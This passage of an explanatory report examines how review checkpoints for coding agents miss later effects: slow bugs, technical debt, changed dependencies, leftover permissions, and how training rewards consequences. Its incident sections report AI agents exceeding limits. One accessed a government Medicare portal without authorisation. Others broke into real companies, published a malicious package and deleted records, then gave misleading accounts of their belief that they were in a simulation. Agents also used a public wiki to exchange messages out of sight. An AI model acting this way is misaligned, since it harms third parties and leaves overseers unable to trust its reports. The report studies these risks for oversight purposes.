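Suppose 4% of people's changes and 8% of agents' changes contain one such bug. After 90 days, 1 − 0.999^90, or about 8.6%, of these bugs have surfaced. Even if every one that surfaces leads to a revert, they add only 0.34 percentage points to the human revert rate and 0.69 to the agents', a difference of about a third of a point. Kraishan's human rate of 11.5% rests on roughly 3,000 merged pull requests, so its standard error (the typical size of its random variation) is √(0.115 × 0.885 / 3,000), or about 0.6 points. That is larger than the difference, so random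 variation would hide a doubling of slow bugs.

After two years, about 52% of the bugs would have surfaced and the difference would be about 2.1 points, which a sample of that size could detect. By then, though, few people will usually still be using the agent. The agents in Kraishan's sample worked in late 2024 and the first half of 2025, and developers have since moved on to newer models.

A longer window also makes it harder to know which change caused a failure, because other people and agents will have edited the code in between. A standard method, SZZ, traces the lines repaired in a bug fix back to the commit that introduced them. Rahman and colleagues report that changing only the algorithm that compares two versions of a file changes SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of bug-fix commits.

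### Do agents leave more late defects than people?

The evidence does not yet show how long these defects last. The best comparison suggests that agents' changes need repair within a month somewhat more often than people's changes in the same projects. Within three months, people's changes are reverted more often than some agents' and less often than others', but the controls for this comparison are weaker. For later defects, Liu and colleagues have more than nine months of data but no human comparison group, and their tools detect only flaws that were visible from the start. Rahman and colleagues have a human group and at least five months of data, but they record edits, so they miss bugs that nobody has discovered.

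To answer this question, a study would need to follow agents' and people's changes to the same projects for years, trace each reported failure to the change that caused it, and compare how long the two groups' defects took to be reported. The researchers would also need to know who reviewed each change, since a defect that a careful reviewer missed is better evidence about checkpoints than one that nobody looked for. Until someone does this, the flat revert rates do not prove that review catches slow defects, and the 22.7% figure does not prove that agents leave unusually many.

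A firm that merges more code will have more late defects even if the defect rate is the same. If each change at the company in He and colleagues' study is as likely to contain a latent bug as before, 3.1 times the volume means about 3.1 times as many new latent bugs a month. The number of code reviewers there grew only 1.5 times.

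## Does accepted agent code make later work harder?

An accepted change can be free of defects and still make the next change slower or riskier to write. Programmers call this technical debt, the extra work or risk that a shortcut creates for later when it is used to meet an immediate need. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* that a flaw in AI-generated code is not debt if developers fix it before it makes later changes harder. Whether a shortcut becomes debt therefore depends on work that nobody has requested yet when the reviewer approves the change.

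### How small costs add up

Suppose the billing company keeps asking for small changes to the function that works out what a cancelling customer owes. After the refunds for prepaid customers, it asks for yearly plans, discount codes, a student price, a free trial and a price for charities. Each time, an agent adds a condition and a test in a pull request of a few lines, and the engineer reads it, finds nothing wrong and approves it. By autumn the function has six yes-or-no conditions, which can combine in 2^6 = 64 ways, and the tests cover perhaps ten of them. A seventh condition would double the combinations to 128. The engineer never saw this problem in a diff because it built up across all of them.

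Some invented figures show how the cost grows. Say a typical change to the function takes 100 minutes, and each shortcut adds two minutes to every later change because there is one more condition to read and keep in mind. The second change takes 102 minutes, the third 104, and the fifty-first 200. Over the first fifty changes the shortcuts have cost

2 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 2,450 minutes,

or about 41 hours, although no change took more than two minutes longer than the one before it.

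Rejecting the shortcuts would not obviously have been better. If an agent needs an extra half hour to write a change cleanly, and this saves two minutes on each later change, it takes fifteen later changes to recover the time. An engineer who expects only three should accept the shortcut, and she can be right each time she does so, given what she knows. To make better decisions, she would have to forecast how often the company will change this function.

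### The same task from two starting points

An agent may do worse over a sequence of tasks because its own earlier code makes the work harder, or because the later tasks are harder anyway. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two explanations by running each later task twice. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, consists of 100 chains of three tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, drawn from the histories of 50 Python projects on GitHub. For the second and third tasks in each chain, the agent starts once from the code that the project's developers wrote for the preceding tasks, and once from the code that it wrote for them itself. The instruction, the model and the tests stay the same. Each task begins in a fresh session, so only the code carries over from one task to the next.

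The agents never see the tests that decide whether they succeeded. Before using a chain, Pan and colleagues applied the developers' own changes in order and checked that the code at each stage passed the tests from every earlier task, except the few that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. If a test from an earlier task fails in an agent's chain, the agent's code is responsible.

The experiment tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two language models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and produced 1,996 pairs of later tasks. Agents' success rate on these tasks was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model showed a loss, from 0.5 to 9.5 points. On the first task of each chain, where both runs start from identical code, the difference was 1.8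 points in the opposite direction, so random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation. The average loss was 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third.

A maintainer also wants earlier work to keep functioning. When Pan and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the tests of all earlier tasks passed too, agents solved 33.6% of tasks starting from the developers' code and 19.6% starting from their own. In 68% of the pairs, the code that an agent inherited from itself already failed a test from an earlier task.

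| Code the agent inherits from itself | Pairs | Solved with all earlier tests passing, from developers' code | Same, from the agent's own code | Difference in points | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |

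Part of the 21.9-point loss comes from how the results are counted. An agent that inherits a failing test gets no credit unless it repairs the failure, even though nobody told it to. The last column does not have this problem, and the loss there is also largest where the inherited code was already broken. Weighted by the number of pairs, the group with already broken code accounts for about nine-tenths of the overall 5.6 points.

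One case from Pan and colleagues suggests why. They asked Claude Code, running on the DeepSeek model, to give a diff-reading library a helper that accepts a diff as text. The agent dropped the line-ending characters when it split the text into lines, and its code failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let another part of the library accept text as well. The agent solved it when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it found and reused the faulty line-splitting and failed. Similarly, the second billing agent built the refunds on a function that divides by thirty.

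The disadvantage disappeared where the inherited code passed all earlier tests. Pan and colleagues also removed 28 pairs where the earlier changes had already completed the new task or where they could not check whether they had. In the remaining 619, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' code, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1. They conclude that the debt agents leave to later agents consists mainly of failing tests, and that agent code that keeps the tests passing is as good a starting point as the developers' code.

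That conclusion is sound for large effects over short chains, but weaker for smaller effects or longer chains. The +2.7 comes from the stricter measure, which also requires earlier tests to pass. For the new task alone, the difference was −1.1 points (interval −3.8 to +1.6), so a modest loss is possible. The tasks in this group were also easier, since agents starting from the developers' code solved 54.3% of them and only 23.7% of the others.

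The main limit is that the chains of tasks are short. By the third task an agent has inherited at most two of its own changes, and in the invented billing example two shortcuts add four minutes to a 100-minute job. On the 325 tasks that agents solved from both starting points, they used a median of 3% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) on their own code, with an interval from about 3% fewer to 8% more. We can't distinguish a 4% slowdown from none with those data, so technical debt that takes fifty changes to cause problems would not show up. The projects are also small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python, and the developers' own solutions changed a median of one file and 17 lines. Pan and colleagues say that the extra work may compound over longer sequences.

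### What a reviewer would have seen

No person reviewed the agents' code in SWE-Maintain, so any lesson for a checkpoint is an inference. The broken behaviour already existed at the handoff, and the right test could have exposed it then. But the agents worked without such tests, and a reviewer who had only the diff, the agent's description and the agent's own tests would have been in much the same position. In the diff-reading library, she would have seen a short, reasonable-looking helper that splits text into lines. To notice the fault, she would have had to run a diff through the helper and compare the result with the existing code's.

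The 68% still overstates how much the reviewer would miss. Pan and colleagues found that in 28% of the tasks that left failures behind, the agent had produced no valid change, which any reviewer would notice. In another 26%, the tests used names or function signatures that the agent's code did not have. Some of these tests require the names the developers chose, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted the agent's version. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results, which a reviewer is most likely to miss. The recorded output was too thin to classify the rest. The agents also solved only about 43% of the first tasks, so much of what their successors inherited was plainly unsuccessful work that a checkpoint is meant to send back.

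If reviewers had sent back every change with a failure in it, the remaining code would resemble the group in which Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage. This is encouraging for checkpoint review, but it depends on reviewers catching failures, and Mäntylä and Lassenius found that reviewers mostly comment on how easy the code is to read and change. Over a few steps, it matters most that everything that worked before still works. Running the tests of all earlier tasks after each change would catch some of the failures that reviewers miss.

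It would not cover all of it, because those tests check only what somebody has already asked for. In a second case, Pan and colleagues asked Claude Code to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which had dropped the built-in function xrange. The project's developer had defined the old name once for the whole file, so any code there could keep using it. The agent replaced the name only in the places that the task touched. Both solutions passed the tests for this task and the next. The project then gained new code that used the old name. On the third task, which had nothing to do with Python versions, 8 of 10 tests failed for the agent's version because the name did not exist.

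The benchmark's design contributed to this failure. The people who wrote the later code knew that the name was available, but anyone working on the agent's version would probably have seen an error at once and fixed it. Still, no test failed at either of two successive handoffs, so a reviewer could only have guessed that someone would want the old name again.

### Longer chains and messier code

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) follow agents over more steps in *SlopCodeBench*, for which they wrote 36 programming problems of three to eight steps each. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for a pattern, then has to support two more languages, then a more complex kind of pattern, and so on. At each step, the agent receives the new requirements and the program it has written so far, but no record of its earlier sessions. The requirements specify only what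 the program must do, so the agent chooses the internal structure and has to work with it in later steps.

No agent passed every test at every step of any problem. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, passed all tests at 14.8% of the 196 steps. Tests from earlier steps still apply at later ones, so one early mistake can make every later step fail. When Orlanski and colleagues counted only the current step's tests, the highest share of steps passed rose to 28.1%. The average cost of a step more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem.

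They also measured the code itself. One of their measures, structural erosion, starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises by one with each simple condition. Each function gets a weight,

weight = complexity × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the total weight that lies in functions with a complexity above 10. A program with one function of complexity 20 and 100 lines (weight 200) and ten functions of complexity 3 and 16 lines (weight 12 each) has an erosion of 200/320, or about 0.63. The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns.

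Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard Python tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth step, the function had 240 lines, and the agent had replaced the standard tool with a hand-written loop in which each of seven options had its own nearly identical pair of branches.

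Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 Python projects on GitHub. Average erosion was 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs, and average verbosity was 0.19 against 0.44. Erosion rose in 53% of the human histories. They also report that agents' code erodes about five times as fast per step, but the steps differ between the two groups. An agent's step adds a whole feature to a young program, while the human figures come from commits sampled at random from projects that are often large and old, where a typical commit changes little of the code. The differences in average erosion and verbosity, and the share of runs that got worse, are better evidence than the speed.

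Instructions to write cleaner code helped only at the start. With a prompt that listed patterns to avoid, three OpenAI models wrote code with 34% to 58% less erosion, but only GPT-5.4 ended a problem with better code than it began with. The share of steps at which all tests passed fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. A reviewer who insists on tidy code at each checkpoint might likewise reduce the debt at any given moment without changing its tendency to grow.

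SlopCodeBench cannot show that the mess caused the failures. Each agent works only from its own code, and later steps may cost more because the program is bigger or the requirements are harder. Pan and colleagues looked for such a link in their shorter chains. Among the 619 pairs with sound inherited code, they tested whether six properties of the earlier change, including its size and complexity, made the agent more likely to fail a task that it could solve from the developers' code. None did, although there were only 36 such failures. The clearest pattern was that an earlier change helped when it had touched the functions that the next task needed.

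### When people do the later work

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, about half of them using AI assistants, and produced 76 valid solutions. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and were asked to add another feature without AI. The second phase therefore tested only people, and agents may cope better or worse with awkward code.

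The developers who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and those who extended code written without AI took 173. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). Code quality scores were almost the same in both groups, 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10, and so was test coverage.

The data do not establish that AI-assisted code is no harder to extend, though people often summarise the study that way. Borg and colleagues planned for 128 developers in the second phase but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Their interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. About half of all participants did not finish in one sitting, so many of the times are their own estimates. The tools date from late 2024, and nobody in the first phase handed the whole task to an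 autonomous agent. The first author works at CodeScene, the company whose quality score the study uses, though that does not affect the completion times.

The code from the second phase does show faint signs that complexity accumulated. The original application searched by text, the first task added a limit on cooking time, and the second added a limit on cost. Among the developers who built on AI-assisted solutions, 18% had a long compound condition in their final code that checked several of these at once, compared with 3% of the others. The developers who built on AI-assisted solutions were also more likely to make an already complicated method worse (55% against 31%), but more likely to remove such a method altogether (20% against 9%). Some of these differences will be due to chance, because there were many comparisons and no correction for their number. Developers also took shortcuts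 themselves. One in the second phase reorganised part of the code to make it easier to think about, left the rest in the old style, and remarked that this would cause trouble for whoever came next.

Another approach is to watch real projects for months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had no Cursor settings file. The first appearance of that file in a project marks the date of adoption. The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares how the two groups changed over the same months so that trends affecting both cancel out.

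The adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month as they otherwise would have, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from code-checking tools rose by 30% on average and total complexity by 42%, and both stayed up after the burst of new code ended.

Most of this increase comes from the amount of code. After He and colleagues controlled for each project's growth, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on the number of warnings, and the effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. A team that wrote as much code as quickly by hand would apparently have collected nearly as many warnings. The people who maintain the project still have the same amount of debt to deal with.

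He and colleagues then asked whether the debt explains the lost speed. In their model, projects that become more complex add fewer lines the following month. But complexity would have to increase about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel out the gain from Cursor, far more than they observed. They think many developers probably grew frustrated with the tool and stopped using it. Lines added per month is also a poor measure of difficulty, since a team that spends a month simplifying its code may add hardly any.

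### Why the results differ

The four studies seem to disagree, but each asked a different question about later work.

| Study | Who does the later work | How much later work | What counts as harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | The same agent, in a fresh session | Two further tasks | Failing tests | Clear loss on broken code, no measurable loss on sound code |
| Orlanski and colleagues | The same agent, in a fresh session | Two to seven further steps | Complex and redundant code, failing tests | Structure gets worse in about three-quarters of runs |
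| Borg and colleagues | A new developer without AI | One further task | Time, code quality score | No difference detected |
| He and colleagues (Cursor) | The project's developers, some still using Cursor | Several months | Warnings, complexity, lines added | More warnings and complexity, short-lived gain in speed |

The Java experiment is closer to SWE-Maintain than the headline results suggest, because Borg and colleagues passed on only solutions that had passed an acceptance test. Their second developers therefore always inherited working code, like the agents in the group where Pan and colleagues found no disadvantage. For both people and agents, any added difficulty over one or two steps on working code was too small for these studies to detect.

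The two studies that report growing debt follow the code for longer and measure its structure. It is reasonable to assume that complex code is harder to change, and He and colleagues offer some support for this. But neither study compares the same later task on tidy and untidy code, as Pan and colleagues and Borg and colleagues do. The missing experiment is a paired comparison over dozens of changes, each accepted by a reviewer. It would show whether the two minutes per change in the billing example are real.

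The studies also differ in which code later work builds on. SlopCodeBench carries every program forward, however broken, while the Cursor projects kept whatever their developers chose to merge. None of the four studies had a person review each change under controlled conditions and then measured how much harder the accepted changes made later work.

### Code that nobody on the team wrote

Debt can also build up outside the code, as gaps in the team's understanding. An engineer who approves an agent's function may learn only that it looks right, and not why it is written that way, which she would have learned by writing it herself. After enough approvals, the team could own a system that none of its members can explain.

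Many developers worry that accepted agent code makes later work harder. Jahan and colleagues surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026 and interviewed 20 of them. Of the ten kinds of debt they asked about, the risk to collaboration, learning and skills drew the most agreement, at 73.0%. Participants also worried about understanding their code less well. Nearly 90% said they regularly check AI-generated code, most often by reading it. The statement they rated was about what AI "may" do, and the survey recorded what people expect and remember without testing what they understood.

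Borg and colleagues come closer to measuring this, but all of their second-phase developers were new to the code they received. These developers extended AI-assisted code about as quickly as other code, as far as so small a sample can tell. The experiment did not compare developers who wrote a system with developers who only approved it, so it does not test whether approving code instead of writing it makes a developer's later work harder. Borg and colleagues list this kind of "cognitive debt" among the risks for future work. One of their first-phase participants, who had let Cursor do most of the work, reported feeling "more like a product manager than a programmer".

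A study could test for lost understanding by having two groups build the same application over several months, one writing the code and the other reviewing what agents write. Each group would then have to find a fault without AI, and the difference in time would measure the loss. None of the studies discussed here has done this.

If engineers come away with a weak understanding of the agent code they accept, this would matter for checkpoints in particular, because each review draws on what the reviewer already knows. If a charity on a yearly plan complains in October about a wrong refund, the engineer may have to read the billing function as if for the first time, although she approved every line of it. She also has to judge the agent's repair.

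## What can follow when an agent changes dependencies, permissions or outside systems?

The billing engineer could reread every line her agents have written, but the system's behaviour also depends on packages that strangers publish, access that stays open after a task ends, and other people's computers. An agent can change any of these in one episode, and the diff may show only one new line or nothing.

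### How a package can change after approval

Most programs rely on packages, which are bundles of code that other people write and publish. A project lists the packages it needs, called its dependencies, in a manifest file. JavaScript projects usually get theirs from a public registry called npm. Version numbers normally have three parts. By convention, an increase in the last part means a repair, an increase in the middle part means new features, and an increase in the first part means the update may break programs that use the package.

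A manifest often gives a range instead of one version. The entry "^1.13.0" accepts version 1.13.0 and any later 1.x version, which lets fixes arrive without anyone requesting them. A machine that installs the project from the manifest alone normally takes the newest release in the range, so the same entry can install one version in March and another in April.

A lock file prevents later installations from getting different package versions. It records the exact version of every package installed, including the packages that those packages need. It only works if the team keeps the file with the project and the build installs from it.

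Suppose in mid-March 2026 the company asks an agent to build a feature that fetches exchange rates for foreign customers. The agent adds axios, a popular package for sending web requests, with the range ^1.13.0. The project has no lock file. The engineer tries the feature, looks up the installed version, finds nothing wrong with it and approves.

On 31 March an attacker hijacked the npm account of an axios maintainer and published two malicious releases, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4 (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026). Each release pulled in another package, named to resemble a genuine one, that installed a program for controlling the machine remotely. npm removed the releases after about three hours. If the company's build server installed the project during that time, it would have fetched 1.14.1 and run the attacker's code, even though nobody had edited the project since the review.

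Reading the axios source code would not have exposed the attack. *When trust becomes a weapon*, from the United Nations University (UNU), explains that neither release changed that code and that the only addition was the new dependency. The malware also replaced its traces with a clean decoy, according to Trend Micro (2026), so an engineer who checked the files the next day might have seen nothing unusual. SANS Institute (2026) reports that lock files protected organisations that had pinned axios to an earlier version. The attack did not depend on AI, and a version range written by a person would have let in the same release.

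A project's risk depended on how often it installed packages. One that installed them without a lock file once a week, at a random time, had a 3 in 168 chance of hitting a three-hour window, or about 2%. Installing daily raised the chance to 12.5%, and a project that rebuilt every hour was certain to hit it. Builds usually follow merges, so a team whose agents merge changes all day is more exposed than one that merges on Fridays.

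Locking dependency versions can also cause problems later. A version that looked sound in March may turn out to have a security hole in June, and a locked project keeps the hole until someone updates the dependency. To address this danger, *YUL* (2026) presents a system that blocks coding agents from declaring stale dependencies, meaning those whose declarations do not resolve to the package's latest release. A guide from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, recommends telling agents to prefer the latest stable release, but a prompt cannot guarantee that they do.

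For three hours on 31 March, though, the latest release of axios was malicious, and a rule of always taking the newest release would have selected it. Waiting a few days before accepting any release would have avoided this attack, but it would also delay urgent fixes. Under either policy, when the engineer approves a change in March, she can't know whether it will still be safe to run in June.

### Which packages agents choose

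*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests from the AIDev dataset and found that 1.3% of them, about 350, added a new dependency. Of these, 75.0% specified a version, which language models rarely do when people ask them for code directly. Specifying a version is better than giving none, but a specification such as "^1.13.0" still allows later versions.

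*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found far more activity in the same dataset, with 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 agent pull requests. It classed 45% of them as additions. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 1.3%. A few pull requests that each add hundreds of packages could explain some of the gap. Counting different files could also explain some of it, because one new package can add dozens of entries to a lock file.

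The benchmark paper also checked the chosen versions against public records of vulnerabilities. When agents added or updated a dependency, 2.46% of the versions they chose had a vulnerability that was already public when the pull request opened, a higher share than for people. Across all their dependency changes, agents fixed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924. Patched versions were often available, and moving to one later can require a disruptive upgrade. An automatic scan on the day of the review can find known vulnerabilities, but not undiscovered ones.

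Language models also recommend packages that do not exist. Anyone can register an unused package name for free, so an attacker can collect names that models tend to invent and publish malware under them. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails at once, and the agent or the reviewer will normally notice. The risk is greater when nobody runs the installation during the episode, for example because the name appears only in setup instructions or an optional feature.

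Newer models still invent package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that frontier models that year invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned. The model with the lowest rate mentioned invented names 1,098 times over 39,969 prompts. These mentions covered 605 different names, so some came up repeatedly. An attacker needs that repetition to predict which names to register. People had already registered some of the invented names, at least one of them with malware. The models also still suggested names that had hosted malware in the past.

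*Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports a higher figure for coding models that people run on their own computers. Its classifier flagged 179 of 823 package names (21.7%) as invented, but only half of those, or about 11% of all the names, were missing from PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The other half existed but had suspicious-looking records. These were lookalikes that may or may not be harmful. The most frequent was "pil", which resembles Pillow, a genuine package for handling images. A reviewer who checks only that a package exists would have passed these lookalikes.

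### What stays behind when the task ends

An agent working on a real computer can make changes to it that remain even if the engineer rejects the pull request. The case for short episodes assumes instead that only the accepted result carries over after a handoff.

An access grant belongs to an account and lasts until someone removes it. Suppose the agent building refunds finds that the billing program can read payments but not send them, so it gives the program's account permission to send money. The engineer approves the change because refunds need it. In July the company stops automatic refunds and deletes the code. The account can still send money, so a bug introduced in August in any program that runs under it could cause a mistaken payment.

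A stored password or access key works for whoever holds it until it expires or someone cancels it. If the agent saves the payment provider's key in a file for a two-hour test and the key stays valid for ninety days, a thief who finds the file can use the key long after the test ends.

In *Medibank data breach*, the Australian privacy regulator, the OAIC, alleges a sequence of this kind in a 2022 case that involved no AI agent. An employee of a contractor to the health insurer Medibank saved the credentials for an administrator account in a browser, which copied them to a personal device. This caused no visible trouble that day, but malware stole the credentials around 7 August. The attacker tested them on 12 August and logged on around 23 August. The breach exposed data on about 9.7 million current and former customers, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government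 health portal* (2026).

Agents can leave credentials behind and can also exploit leftover ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 obtained a security company's credentials and used them to reach more of that company's infrastructure.

Scheduled jobs and running servers keep acting without anyone deciding again. An agent might set up a nightly job that recalculates what cancelled customers owe. The job works until September, when the company starts storing prices in cents instead of dollars, and then it writes wrong amounts every night. Or the agent might start a small web server to preview an invoice page and never stop it. The server keeps showing customer data to anyone who can reach it, long after the engineer has forgotten the preview. Nobody seems to have counted how often coding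 agents leave permission grants, jobs or servers behind, so these examples show only what is possible.

Some agent systems also save notes for later sessions. Suppose the first billing agent records that a billing month has thirty days. When the complaints arrive in June, the engineer corrects the function but doesn't know about the note. In September, an agent reads the note and bases the yearly plan on a 360-day year.

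The nearest documented case involves a public website rather than a memory file. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board, and that OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks. Messages on a wiki can remain after the agents' session ends, and a reviewer who inspected only the agents' workspace would not have found them.

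### Effects on other people's systems

While testing the refund feature, an agent might send real emails to forty customers. The emails never appear in the diff, and rejecting the pull request cannot unsend them. Customers are affected immediately, but the company finds out later. Two AI developers disclosed much more serious cases in 2026, with enough dates to show how long discovery can take.

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine accessed non-public files on a portal that the agency Services Australia runs to publish statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was doing an internal evaluation without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), and told the agency on 10 September,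 84 days after the access.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI sent its warning to an email address for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

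The agent had created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records or of any lasting access. Cyprus Mail reported that the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. The government then shut down the old portal and began moving its public data elsewhere, according to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of AI-related cyber risks. They call for officials to consider deadlines for reporting such incidents, but they create no duty to report yet, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

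Anyone who read only the agent's answer about medical spending would have had little reason to suspect any of this. OpenAI found it by searching billions of past evaluation and training runs, too many for people to have read each one as it ended.

Anthropic began a similar search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents among 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations, the earliest from April. Claude had been told to break into fictional targets and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic began notifying them on 27 July, and the two it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions.

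Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of one company's live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI that stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to the security company mentioned earlier, which the model had not known about when it published the package. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

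In September, a follow-up assessment from Anthropic (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 had also deleted records. In July, Anthropic had accepted the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation, but it now judged that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. So the agents' own accounts misled people who had the complete records of the runs. A reviewer with only a summary would find such accounts even harder to check.

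Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed because it left out a set of runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | Time to discovery | When the affected organisation heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June 2026 | 11 August | 54 days | 10 September |
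| Earliest incident in Anthropic's July disclosure | April 2026 | 24 July | 85 to 114 days | From 27 July |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January 2026 | August | 6 to 8 months | By the September report |

These delays mainly reflect how long it took anyone to start looking, since Anthropic found its first three incidents within a day of starting its search. The table also leaves out undiscovered incidents, which could have gone unnoticed for longer.

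Anthropic's models were instructed to attack something and ran without the safeguards of its public products, and the company thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a billing agent would do such things. But they show that an agent's actions can have effects far beyond its aims. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercises, and no run lasted longer than about 34 hours of active work.

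### What a list of changed settings would show

The company could build a tool that compares its own systems before and after each episode and gives the engineer every difference, including package versions, permissions, stored keys, scheduled jobs, running programs and saved notes. She would see that axios had a version range and no lock file, along with the new permission to send money, the payment key, the nightly job, the preview server and the note about thirty-day months. She could remove whatever the company no longer needed. The list might be long, and she would still have to recognise which items mattered.

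For some changes, the list would show a weakness but not how it is later exploited. In mid-March it could show the version range ^1.13.0, but not a malicious release from 31 March. It could show an unregistered package name in the setup instructions, but not who will register it. In April it would show the right to send money, but the program that misuses that right might not exist until August.

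The list would not include the emails, since sending them changes no setting. Messages on a wiki or a package on PyPI are on machines that the company cannot compare before and after. Copying data may not change a setting, even on the machine that holds the data. Services Australia could have found the agent's test file by comparing its Medicare server before and after 18 June, provided the file was still there, but it would not have learned which non-public files the agent had read.

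## Does a checkpoint stop training from rewarding later effects?

The engineer's review in April did not catch the wrong invoices in May. Those invoices could still influence the model behind the agent if its developer trains the model on something that depends on what happens in May. It can be hard to tell whether the training depends on that, because a developer may call a stretch of work an episode without training on it as one.

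### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith calls the reward horizon the incentivized episode. He distinguishes it from the intuitive episode, which is whatever natural-seeming unit a developer decides to call an episode, such as a game for a chess program, a conversation for a chatbot or a pull request for a coding agent. To find the incentivized episode, a developer has to look at how the training algorithm computes its updates, and may have to run an experiment.

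Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in response to reward. A consequence that occurs after the last adjustment cannot have influenced the parameters. In Carlsmith's example, a training run that starts on 1 January and ends on 1 July has an incentivized episode of at most six months, though it could be much shorter.

The unit developers call an episode often matches the period over which training rewards effects, because developers tend to choose a unit after which everything resets. For example, one chess game doesn't affect the starting position of the next. The two differ when something carries over from one unit to the next. Developers score a language model's prediction of each token, so somemight call a single token an episode. But training also rewards computations that only help predict later tokens, because the model reuses its earlier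 computations when it makes those predictions.

### Take one or give ten

Carlsmith imagines an agent that chooses each day between taking 1 point of reward for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. The developer calls each day an episode. An agent that always takes earns 1 point a day, and one that always gives earns 10 a day from the second day on. This higher total does not by itself mean that training will teach the agent to give.

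The simplest policy gradient methods teach the agent to take, because they make an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it in the same episode. Taking earns one point more than giving, whatever yesterday's agent did. If yesterday's agent gave, today's agent gets 10 for giving and 11 for taking, and if yesterday's agent took, today's gets 0 for giving and 1 for taking.

Carlsmith was unsure about one detail. An agent that starts the day with a gift gets more reward than usual, so training might reinforce the habit of giving that produced the gift. For the simplest method, the arithmetic rules this out. Let *p* be the probability of giving. After an agent gives and receives reward *r*, the method pushes the log-odds of giving up by *r*(1 − *p*), and after it takes, down by *rp*, both scaled by a learning rate. On a day that starts with a gift, the average push is

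*p* × 10(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*) × 11*p* = −*p*(1 − *p*).

On a day without a gift, the expected update toward giving is *p* × 0 − (1 − *p*) × 1*p*, which is also −*p*(1 − *p*). The 10 points from a gift reinforce whichever action the agent takes on the day they arrive, and on average these effects cancel. Training doesn't credit the points to the previous day's choice. If the developer added tomorrow's reward to today's, giving would be worth 10 and taking 1, and the agent would learn to give.

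Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested a game of this kind with very simple agents and different payoffs. The agents cannot see what they did in the previous round.

| | Takes now | Gives now |
|---|---|---|
| Took last round | −0.5 | −1 |
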